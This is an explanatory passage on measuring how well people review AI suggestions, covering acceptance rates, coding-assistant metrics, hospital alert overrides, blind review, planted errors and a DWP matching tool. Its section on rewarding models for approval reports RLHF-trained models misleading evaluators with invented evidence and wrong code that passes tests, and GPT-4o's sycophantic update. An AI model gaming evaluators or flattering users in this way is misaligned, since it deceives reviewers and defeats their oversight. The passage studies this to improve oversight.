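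Review time is most informative when it is implausibly short. If the clerk accepts a receipt in one second, she cannot have read it, but a longer review does not prove that she checked it well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), adding explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy. People took much longer with the most persuasive explanations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for AI-assisted home search, proposes treating high acceptance combined with little use of explanations as a sign that people are not checking. The first study suggests that this sign could miss people who read every explanation and are still misled.

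Reviewers' acceptance rates are easier to compare if the organisation assigns cases at random. Everyone then receives equally accurate suggestions, so any difference in acceptance beyond chance must come from the reviewers' own catch and false rejection rates. If a clerk accepts 99% while her colleagues accept 90%, she may be missing errors, or they may be rejecting good suggestions. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Those acceptances provide almost no evidence about whether the recommendations were good, so the paper proposes looking for such patterns clinician by clinician.

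The AI's confidence can also help, if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident. Suppose it is right 97% of the time at high confidence and 70% at low confidence. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 2% false rejection rate would accept 96% of the high-confidence suggestions and 81% of the others. With a 10% catch rate, she would accept 98% and 96%. A small gap between the two acceptance rates therefore suggests weak checking. A large gap is harder to interpret if reviewers can see the confidence score, because they may be following the score without checking the case.

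Reversals, such as corrections and successful appeals, come closest to showing whether accepted suggestions were right. But they arrive late and reveal only the errors that somebody notices. An employee may complain if the office wrongly refuses a claim but say nothing if it pays too much.

### When people accept only part of a suggestion

All of these calculations assume that a reviewer either accepts or rejects a suggestion. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that this is often unrealistic in medicine. They criticise researchers for judging clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and give four reasons:

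- Clinicians may adopt part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, without accepting or rejecting the whole.
- The AI may play a different role in a hospital than in an experiment. An alert that appears after a doctor has already ordered the treatment is redundant.
- The AI's task may be only a small part of the clinician's work. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a useful test.
- People may find uses that the designers did not plan, such as using the AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

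Sivaraman and colleagues would keep these measures, but they also want researchers to study AI within realistic work and measure whether it helps clinicians reach their wider goals. Their criticism matters less for the accounts office, where each receipt needs one category and the clerk's choice is the final result. It matters much more for a system that drafts treatment plans. A doctor might keep most of a draft but change the one dangerous line, and counting that draft as accepted would hide the most important correction.

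### When the acceptance rate is useful

The acceptance rate is very easy to collect and available immediately, while evidence about which answers were right may take months. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) uses the override rate, the complement of the acceptance rate, as one indicator of whether workers trust AI appropriately. It warns that published figures are not a benchmark. Override rates from clinical software, for instance, count dismissed pop-up alerts, not reversals of work delegated to an AI. An organisation should therefore compare its acceptance rate with its own past figures.

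The acceptance rate is most useful for spotting sudden failures. Suppose a software fault cuts the recommender's accuracy from 87% to 40% overnight. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors and rejects 2% of right suggestions, acceptance drops from 90% to 63%, which is obvious within a day. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, it drops from 97% to 93%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation in an office that handles 100 receipts a day.

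A central record can reveal a failure that individual reviewers overlook. Most participants in the heart-sound study did not notice the AI's decline, but as a group they accepted only 42% of its suggestions in the last block. Their accuracy in the first block implies that they accepted at least 71% there, so someone watching the combined acceptance rate would have had good reason to investigate.

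An acceptance rate may fall only modestly when recommendations get worse, even if the reviewers are capable. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, had learned to assess calls before the model existed. When the software marked a call for mandatory investigation, they followed the instruction 66% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this fell to 57% when the mark was a mistake. If every mark had become wrong and the workers had kept treating mistaken marks the same way, acceptance would have dropped by only nine points.

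## Tracking acceptance in practice and training models on it

Software companies have tracked acceptance rates for years. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion with a keystroke or ignore it. According to LeadDev's report *The rise* (2025), engineering managers adopted the acceptance rate to find out whether anyone was using the software they had paid for. Some have since set targets for it.

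GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* tells managers that a high acceptance rate for editor suggestions indicates that the suggestions are "relevant and useful". This is a weaker claim than saying they are correct, and the rate still depends heavily on what counts as an acceptance.

### How coding assistants count an acceptance

In Copilot's exported data, GitHub counts an acceptance each time a programmer uses a built-in command to insert code into a file or terminal, or presses the Copy button. Pressing the button counts even if she never pastes the code, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not. Each block of code in a reply counts as one output, so a programmer who receives three versions in separate blocks and inserts the best one has accepted one output out of three, although the other two may also have been correct.

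Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks and edit files themselves, don't fit this scheme well. GitHub counts the lines they write as added but not as suggested. Dividing lines added by lines suggested could therefore give Copilot an acceptance rate above 100%.

An agent's work usually reaches other people as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. GitHub's *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026) announced company-wide figures on how many of the agent's pull requests get merged. A merge is the closest equivalent to an accepted suggestion, but it reveals little about the quality of the original proposal. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-written contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written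 ones. It also cites a finding that reviewers with AI help report more minor defects but not a greater number of serious ones. A reviewer may therefore repair much of a pull request before it is merged and still miss a serious mistake.

Acceptance rates for code suggestions can be far lower than the accounts clerk's 94%. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at a company with more than 400 of them accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, presumably because they accepted short suggestions more readily than long ones. A programmer who already knows what she wants to write can ignore a correct suggestion without reading it, while the clerk has to respond to every receipt, so the 33% rate doesn't show that the other two-thirds of suggestions were faulty.

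### How much accepted code survives

Programmers delete or rewrite much of the code they accept. Swarmia's *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that analyses engineering data, warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Copilot but produce a 10-line pull request. *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often changed their minds about suggestions and kept only 52% of the original ones. If that held generally, acceptance counts would overstate the code people keep by a factor of nearly two. The figure is a rough guide, because the researchers surveyed only 29 developers and observed ten at work.

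These developers mostly judged a suggestion by whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct, which they could do before running the code. They may also have accepted suggestions they never meant to keep. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports that developers often regarded AI suggestions as drafts and used the code to get started before refining the design. A developer who deletes an accepted suggestion ten minutes later may have found a mistake in it, or may have used it to work out what to write instead.

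Whether code survives is also an imperfect measure of its accuracy. Faulty code can stay in a product for years if nobody notices the fault, and programmers replace working code when the product changes.

Some influences on acceptance are unrelated to the quality of the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in large-scale industrial data. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer and project had accepted more in the past, and when the developer used an older version of their programming software. Jiang and colleagues propose using such patterns to hold back suggestions that a developer would probably reject.

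Hiding suggestions that developers are likely to reject would spare them interruptions, but it would also raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions. Suppose developers accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, and a filter hides 400, of which they would have accepted only 30. They now accept 270 of 600, so the rate rises from 30% to 45%.

Targets can distort acceptance rates further. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog told LeadDev that developers who feel judged on acceptance may accept more suggestions just to look productive. Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the developer-research company DX, strongly advises against using acceptance as a main measure of productivity. Sabrina Farmer, GitLab's chief technology officer, would track the code over time to see what ends up in production.

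### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* and found that prescribers overrode 52.6%.

A high override rate may mean that the alerts are wrong or irrelevant and clinicians are right to dismiss them. It may also reflect alert fatigue, in which clinicians have seen so many pointless warnings that they stop paying attention to important ones. Both may be true at once, since bad alerts cause the fatigue.

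The override rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to examine individual cases. Nanji and colleagues developed criteria for each type of alert and applied them to a sample of 600 overrides. They judged 53% appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about kidney function. Prescribers had overridden these two types almost equally often. The table shows what those rates imply for 100 alerts of each type.

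| Type of alert | Overridden | Appropriately overridden | Inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78 | 9 | 69 |

The two types of alert had different problems, which the override rates alone do not show. Most of the allergy alerts were unnecessary, so the software needed better rules for when to show them. Most of the kidney alerts warranted a response but did not get one.

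Few researchers report this distinction. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of research on alerts. Ten reported override rates and ten reported acceptance rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one offered a working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. "Override" can also mean dismissing an alert, clicking "acknowledge" and doing nothing, or never responding.

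Even an inappropriate override does not prove fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is the more likely explanation if clinicians override every type of alert at similar rates. If clinicians wrongly dismiss one type but respond differently to others, they may be underestimating the danger it warns of, or the warning may be unclear. The usual remedy for fatigue is to make alerts more specific so that fewer appear. If the problem is an unclear warning, this could remove alerts that patients need, and stating the danger more clearly would work better.

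Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, after allowing for other influences such as workload. If doctors handle 80% of kidney alerts appropriately in their first months with a system and 55% a year later, and neither the alerts nor the patients have changed, fatigue is a reasonable explanation. If they handled only 55% appropriately from the start, the hospital should first ask whether they understood the alert or agreed with it.

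Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is still hypothetical. It could also miss alert fatigue that doctors had already developed from other software before the measurements began.

### When experts adopt the AI's choice

Reviewing cases in this way requires a right answer, or at least agreed criteria. Many professional decisions have neither, because competent people could reasonably choose differently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on how far experts follow an AI in such decisions.

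*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises a study in which Anthropic recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action. Each specialist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The task included four analytical decisions and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know that it had been assigned a side.

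On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option. The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 points) that was not statistically significant. But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This last analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure.

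Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 86% is an acceptance rate, not an error rate, because neither option was wrong. Accuracy contributed nothing to it, since a coin flip determined which option the agent proposed. Asking participants to justify each acceptance would not have exposed the agent's influence, because most would have given its arguments as their own.

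The study used one task with 50 participants, and the researchers had instructed the agent to take a side. An agent without such instructions might argue less firmly and have less influence. But the coin flip spread the agent's influence evenly across both options. An agent in ordinary use might favour the same option for everyone, and its acceptance data would then look like expert consensus.

### Rewarding a model for approval

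An organisation that has recorded thousands of acceptances may want to train its model on them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described how it does this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). In its worked example, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and scores zero if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

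**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The code's correctness affects the reward only through the user's decision to accept it.

Chatbot developers use a related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

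If approval is the reward, training on average favours right suggestions as long as reviewers reject wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. But reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. If they reject a particular kind of error at a lower rate than right answers, training rewards that error more than a right answer.

Suppose the accounts recommender makes 60 obvious errors in 1,000 receipts, of which the clerk catches 80%, and 40 subtle ones, of which she catches 10%. She also rejects 2% of correct suggestions. Training on her decisions mainly discourages the obvious errors, because she accepts most of the subtle ones. The recommender might learn the right categories for those 60 receipts, but where it can't, it might learn to suggest wrong categories that look more plausible.

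| | Suggestion accuracy | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 52% | 93.0% | 48 |
| Obvious errors become right answers | 96% | 10% | 97.7% | 36 |
| Obvious errors become subtle errors | 90% | 10% | 97.2% | 90 |

Acceptance rises by more than four points in both cases, but in one of them nearly twice as many errors enter the ledger. The clerk's catch rate falls to 10% in both cases because only subtle errors remain.

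An early experiment produced a result close to the bottom row. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right, then compared those judgements with the known solutions.

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though the researchers had not trained them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems, so the catch rate fell by the same amounts. On the reading questions, the trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' own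 tests even when it was wrong.

The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures may not apply to current models or to reviewers with more time. But the cause was a reward that depends on what reviewers notice, and this is present wherever developers train models on reviewers' approval.

OpenAI had a related problem in 2025. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

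*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had looked good in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release checks had not included a specific test for sycophancy.

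OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account does not establish how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The episode does show that user approval can look good in a trial even when the developer withdraws the model within days.

Later evidence suggests that user ratings can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, making value judgements for them or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Training on those ratings without other safeguards would risk encouraging such harm.

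### Accepted errors stored as correct labels

A model can also learn from errors that reviewers miss, even when approval is not the reward. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which clinicians accept wrong recommendations, and the algorithm learns from those decisions and repeats the mistakes.

The accounts office would create such a loop if it used last month's ledger to train next month's recommender. Suppose the recommender suggests "travel" for 100 receipts from station cafés. The clerk accepts 60, changes 30 to "meals" and changes 10 to "entertainment". A model that learns the most common category for such receipts will keep suggesting "travel". If the clerk had changed 60 of them to "meals", the model would have learned "meals", which is the right category.

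Retraining corrects a repeated error like this one if reviewers fix it in more than half of the cases, but preserves it if they accept it in more than half. Occasional mistakes on unrelated receipts do less harm because they differ from one another and correct entries outnumber them.

The ledger is also a poor test of the recommender, because a suggestion matches the ledger if and only if the clerk accepted it. In the month described at the start, 94.2% of suggestions matched the ledger, which is the clerk's acceptance rate, but the recommender's true accuracy was 90%.

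The test could even lead the office to reject a better recommender. On the 100 station café receipts, a new recommender that correctly suggested "meals" every time would match only 30 ledger entries, while the old one, which was wrong every time, would match 60. The office would conclude that the old one was twice as accurate on these receipts.

The office can reduce these problems by recording how each entry came about. A category that the clerk chose before seeing any suggestion is better evidence than one she accepted. But removing all accepted suggestions from the training data would create a different bias, because the only reviewed receipts left would be those on which the clerk disagreed with the recommender.

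## Checking accuracy with planted errors, blind review and outcomes

To find out how often its recommender is right, an organisation needs correct answers that do not depend on what its reviewers accepted. It can check a sample of cases, ask people to judge cases without seeing the suggestions, plant errors among the real suggestions, or track later outcomes.

| Procedure | What it estimates | Main cost | How it can mislead |
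|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of suggestions | Suggestion accuracy (a) | Staff time | Checkers may follow the suggestion too |
| Blind second review of the sample | a, catch rate (r), false rejection rate (f) and final accuracy | More staff time, because judges start from scratch | Judges also make mistakes |
| Plant known errors | r, and also f if the organisation plants correct suggestions | Preparing realistic cases | Planted errors may be too easy, or may change how people work |
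| Follow up outcomes | Final accuracy | Months of waiting | Nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to |

### Sampling and the DWP's medical-condition tool

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Employment and Support Allowance to people whose health limits their ability to work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words, and a tool matches the description to a standard list. An agent then reviews the match and decides the claim.

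DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a transparency record published in February 2025, gives the tool's history. The original version, launched in 2020, compared spellings, so it turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure". It matched 35% of conditions correctly. DWP later replaced it with a language model that compares meanings. In a test on 360 real cases, 87% of the new matches were correct. DWP reports a later monthly average of 91.4%.

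A percentage from a random sample has a margin of error. The usual 95% margin is

**margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. For 87% of 360 cases, the margin is about 3.5 points either way, so the true figure was probably between 83.5% and 90.5%. The improvement from 35% is far too large to be luck. It is less clear that accuracy rose again to 91.4%, because DWP does not explain how it calculated the monthly average.

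DWP may have counted the matches that agents left unchanged, which would make 91.4% an acceptance rate. If the tool were still right 87% of the time, and agents rejected 53% of wrong matches and 2% of right ones, they would accept 91.4% of all matches. Counting unchanged matches would also explain how DWP could say it constantly reviews the tool's accuracy when its planned check of a sample of live matches after launch was "still outstanding". The check was outstanding because operational staff seemed content with the tool, but staff who did not notice errors would also be content.

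DWP acknowledges that the tool and the agent can both be wrong on the same claim. It trains agents to check the match and gives them an on-screen task for this, but does not report how many wrong matches they catch, so nobody can calculate the final accuracy. Since 2020 the tool has handled an average of about 14,000 cases a month, of which about 1,800 would be wrong at 87% accuracy. If agents caught and corrected 60% of these, about 740 errors would remain. If they caught and corrected only 20%, nearly 1,500 would remain.

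The margin of error is also valid only if the 360 cases were typical. DWP appears to have collected them by switching on extra logging for a few hours, and claims made on another day might have been harder. It had good reason to limit the logging, since claimants may type sensitive information into the box. Recording a few randomly chosen claims each day for several weeks would give a more representative sample without storing more claims.

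Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. At 87% accuracy, DWP would need about 1,090 cases for a margin of 2 points and about 4,350 for a margin of 1 point. If each case took ten minutes to judge, 1,090 cases would take about 180 hours, which seems modest next to the 42,500 hours that DWP says the tool has saved since 2020.

A sample large enough to measure suggestion accuracy may still be too small to measure the catch rate. Only about 47 of the 360 matches were wrong. If agents had caught 40% of those, the margin of error on their catch rate would be 14 percentage points either way.

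Organisations can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the rejected suggestions than of the accepted ones. In the month described at the start, the accounts clerk rejected 58 suggestions and accepted 942. The office could judge all 58 rejections and a random 200 of the acceptances, which takes 258 judgements instead of 1,000. Suppose it finds that 40 of the rejected suggestions and 13 of the 200 accepted ones were wrong. At that rate, she missed about 61 errors among all 942 acceptances, so she caught 40 of about 101 errors, or 40%. This estimate is rough. She may have missed anywhere from about 30 to 90 errors, which puts her catch rate between 31% and 57%. Checking only the rejections would take less work but would reveal none of the errors she missed.

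### Blind second review

Checkers who can see the AI's suggestion may be misled by it in the same way as the original reviewer. If a tool were right 78% of the time and the checkers missed 40% of its errors, they would report an accuracy of about 87%. DWP does not say whether the people who judged its 360 cases had seen the tool's matches.

In a blind second review, the judge sees the case but not the suggestion or the first reviewer's decision, and records her own answer. The organisation compares her answer with the suggestion, which gives a, and with the final decision, which gives final accuracy. Sorting the cases by whether the suggestion was right also gives r and f.

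Judges make mistakes too, and this affects the catch rate most. Take 1,000 suggestions of which 870 are right, and a reviewer who rejects 60% of wrong suggestions and 2% of right ones. If the judges err on 5% of cases, they will label about 44 right suggestions as wrong. The reviewer accepted nearly all of these, so she appears to have missed 44 more errors than she did, and her measured catch rate falls from 60% to about 45%. (This assumes that the judges never make the same mistake as the AI. If they do, the AI's accuracy will look better than it is.)

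A second judge can settle the cases where the first judge and the AI disagree. She should also check some cases where they agree, or mistakes they share will go undetected. The judges have to decide beforehand what counts as correct. DWP describes matching "chronic fatigue" to "fatigue" as a success, but a judge who had not seen that match might have looked for chronic fatigue syndrome.

Fiedler describes a method that makes a blind sample slightly more precise, called prediction-powered inference. Applied to human review, it corrects the sample's result with the acceptance rate, which the organisation already knows for every case:

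**a ≈ accuracy in the sample + λ × (acceptance rate overall − acceptance rate in the sample)**

The weight λ depends on how closely acceptance follows accuracy, and for the accounts clerk it would be about 0.6. Suppose 91% of the sampled suggestions were right, and she had accepted 96% of the sample, compared with 94.2% of all suggestions. The sample was probably a little easier than usual, so the corrected estimate of accuracy is about 90%.

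Sample checks measure the quality of human review but cannot replace it where the law requires human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that ad hoc spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked.

### Planted threats in airport screening

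Airports have long used planted errors to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately tells her whether the threat was fictional. In the UK this is part of the regulated security programme for cabin baggage. QinetiQ, a defence company, creates the fictional items and checks the quality of the resulting images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, according to its paper *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

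Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in the covert tests. However, the screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted threats. Planted errors may therefore be useful for comparing reviewers or tracking their performance over time, but may still overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

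Each screener had to be tested with about 100 planted threats for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 planted threats per screener in the first six months of the study and 324 in the last six, because screeners' scores had risen and become more alike, making it harder to tell them apart. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

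An office with fewer cases than the airport would need more time for this check. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a clerk who handles 1,000 receipts a month would take more than three months to see 100 planted errors.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI, suggests similar "mystery shopping exercises", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether they disagree with the AI. It does not specify how many cases to use. The results could matter legally, because the ICO warned in *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be much better evidence of assessment than a record of their clicks.

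### From planted errors to suggestion accuracy

Suppose an office's reviewers accept 93% of real suggestions, and that they reject 40% of planted errors and 3% of planted correct suggestions. The formula from the discussion of acceptance rates gives a suggestion accuracy of

**(0.93 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.40 − 0.03) = 0.33 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 89%**

The table shows how uncertain this is when the office has planted only a few errors. It treats the other two rates as exact.

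| Planted errors | Caught | 95% range for the catch rate | Implied suggestion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19–61% | 74–93% |
| 50 | 20 | 26–54% | 83–92% |
| 100 | 40 | 30–50% | 85–91% |
| 200 | 80 | 33–47% | 87–91% |

The false rejection rate matters even more. The estimate would be 85% if that rate were 1% instead of 3%, and 94% if it were 5%. An office that plants only wrong suggestions has to guess the rate, and a small mistake in the guess can outweigh the benefit of planting more errors.

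*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a margin that allows for all three sources of uncertainty. Leaving out its small-sample adjustments, and in the terms used here, it is

**margin = 1.96 ÷ (r − f) × √( A(1 − A)/n + (1 − a)² r(1 − r)/w + a² f(1 − f)/k )**

where A is the acceptance rate on n real suggestions, w is the number of planted errors and k is the number of planted correct suggestions. With 5,000 real suggestions and 500 planted correct ones, the margin is about 4.5 points with 200 planted errors and 7.5 points with 20.

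The paper recommends first testing about ten cases of each type and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, the best division is about three correct suggestions for every wrong one. With 400 planted cases in total, 100 errors and 300 correct suggestions give a margin of 5.8 points, compared with 6.3 for an even split.

Planting errors is an inefficient way to measure suggestion accuracy alone. Judging 360 real cases blind would give a margin of error of about 3.2 points without any planting. The better reason to plant errors is to measure the catch rate, because a good recommender makes so few real mistakes. An organisation would have to judge about 20,000 cases to find 200 real errors from a recommender that is right 99% of the time.

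The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones. If they catch 40% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the recommender's true accuracy is 85%, not 89%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that, in a similar correction for AI evaluations, adding test cases narrows the margin of error but does not make the test cases more like the real ones. An organisation can make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes the recommender has made, including some that reviewers missed.

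### Whether planting errors changes how people review

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people find a larger share of things that appear more often. Airports want this effect because real bombs are so rare. But if an organisation later stops planting errors, the catch rate it measured while planting will overstate how many errors reviewers catch afterwards. If planted errors make up 3% of what reviewers see, the share of wrong suggestions rises from 13% to about 16% with a recommender that is wrong 13% of the time, but from 1% to about 4% with one that is wrong 1% of the time, so reviewers of the more accurate recommender see errors four times as often.

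Reviewers may also lose confidence in the recommender and reject more of its correct suggestions, as Bainbridge feared when she warned against making computers fail on purpose. The airport's system could not detect this because it did not record false alarms separately from bags rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

People may behave differently when they know about the tests. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the airport was monitoring them. Telling staff that tests take place, but not which cases are tests, seems fairer than testing them in secret, and any extra care they take will last if the testing continues. But some reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite research at an international airport where screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.

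Immediate feedback helps reviewers learn but also changes how they handle the next case. At airports, screeners who encounter threats only in tests may also assume a bag is safe once the feedback shows that it contained no fictional threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well. An office that mainly wants to measure its catch rate could delay feedback until the end of the month.

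An organisation can measure the effect of planting errors by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. Blind judges then check a sample of real cases from both halves. If the reviewers with planted errors catch 55% of real errors and the others catch 40%, planting has improved the review, and the 55% figure would overstate the catch rate of a team without planted errors.

### Keeping planted errors out of real decisions

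A fictional bomb exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets nothing dangerous through. If she reports it, the system removes it and she has to inspect the bag again in case it also contains a real threat.

An error planted in live office work can do real damage, because a clerk who accepts it puts a wrong entry in the ledger. The DWP's process would make this harder to prevent, because its software registers a claim under the closest match before the agent reviews it, so a planted wrong match would already be in the benefit system.

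The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of closed cases that look like new ones. Some airports do this with checked baggage by inserting complete, prepared images of bags between the images of real ones. No passenger's bag is involved, and the airport can also insert images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. The copies must not be able to trigger a payment, a letter or an entry in a live record.

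If an organisation has to use live cases, it should hold every decision on a planted error until the software has restored the right answer, and a named person should confirm at the end of each day that no planted errors remain. It should also keep planted cases out of its acceptance rate and its training data. Otherwise the recommender might learn from the planted errors.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

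An organisation can use known answers from blind review or planted cases to score how well reviewers use the AI's advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure the two separately. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are the separate measures for ordinary review.

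If reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's, two more specific measures become available. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI was right and her first answer was wrong.
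- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which she kept her first answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong.

In the earlier example where the clerk answered first, she was right on 70 of the 100 receipts that the AI got wrong. She gave up 28 of those answers and kept 42, so her RSR is 60%. Suppose she was also wrong at first on 200 of the 900 receipts that the AI got right, and switched to its answer on 150 of them. Her RAIR is then 75%. A clerk who always followed the AI would have an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, so neither figure means much alone.

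Neither measure counts the 30 receipts that both the clerk and the AI got wrong. Unless she corrects some of these, she ends up with the right category on only 42% of the wrong suggestions, well below her RSR.

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) measures reliance with a single combined score. Across six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals, it found appropriate reliance in only 28% of cases. When a clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted as appropriate only if the clinician became more confident, so the remaining cases do not necessarily show misuse of the AI. The clinicians' accuracy improved overall, and when they disagreed with the AI they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

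Simple agreement is even harder to interpret. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but that the AI's effect on decision quality varied greatly between tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, concludes that researchers have not settled on common measures. Twenty of the studies used novices, so their scores are a weak benchmark for professionals. An organisation would do better to report r and f, and to add RAIR and RSR from occasional tests in which reviewers answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

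### When nobody sees the result of the rejected option

Real outcomes can show whether final decisions were right without relying on anyone's opinion, but, like appeals and corrections, they arrive late and miss some errors. For example, a wrong medical match that did not affect a DWP claimant's award might never be discovered.

Some outcomes cannot be observed because the decision itself prevents them, as with the detained defendants in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also arises when a judge chooses between releasing a defendant without payment and requiring cash bail. Checking only the defendants released without payment would reveal the judge's mistaken releases but none of her needless bail orders.

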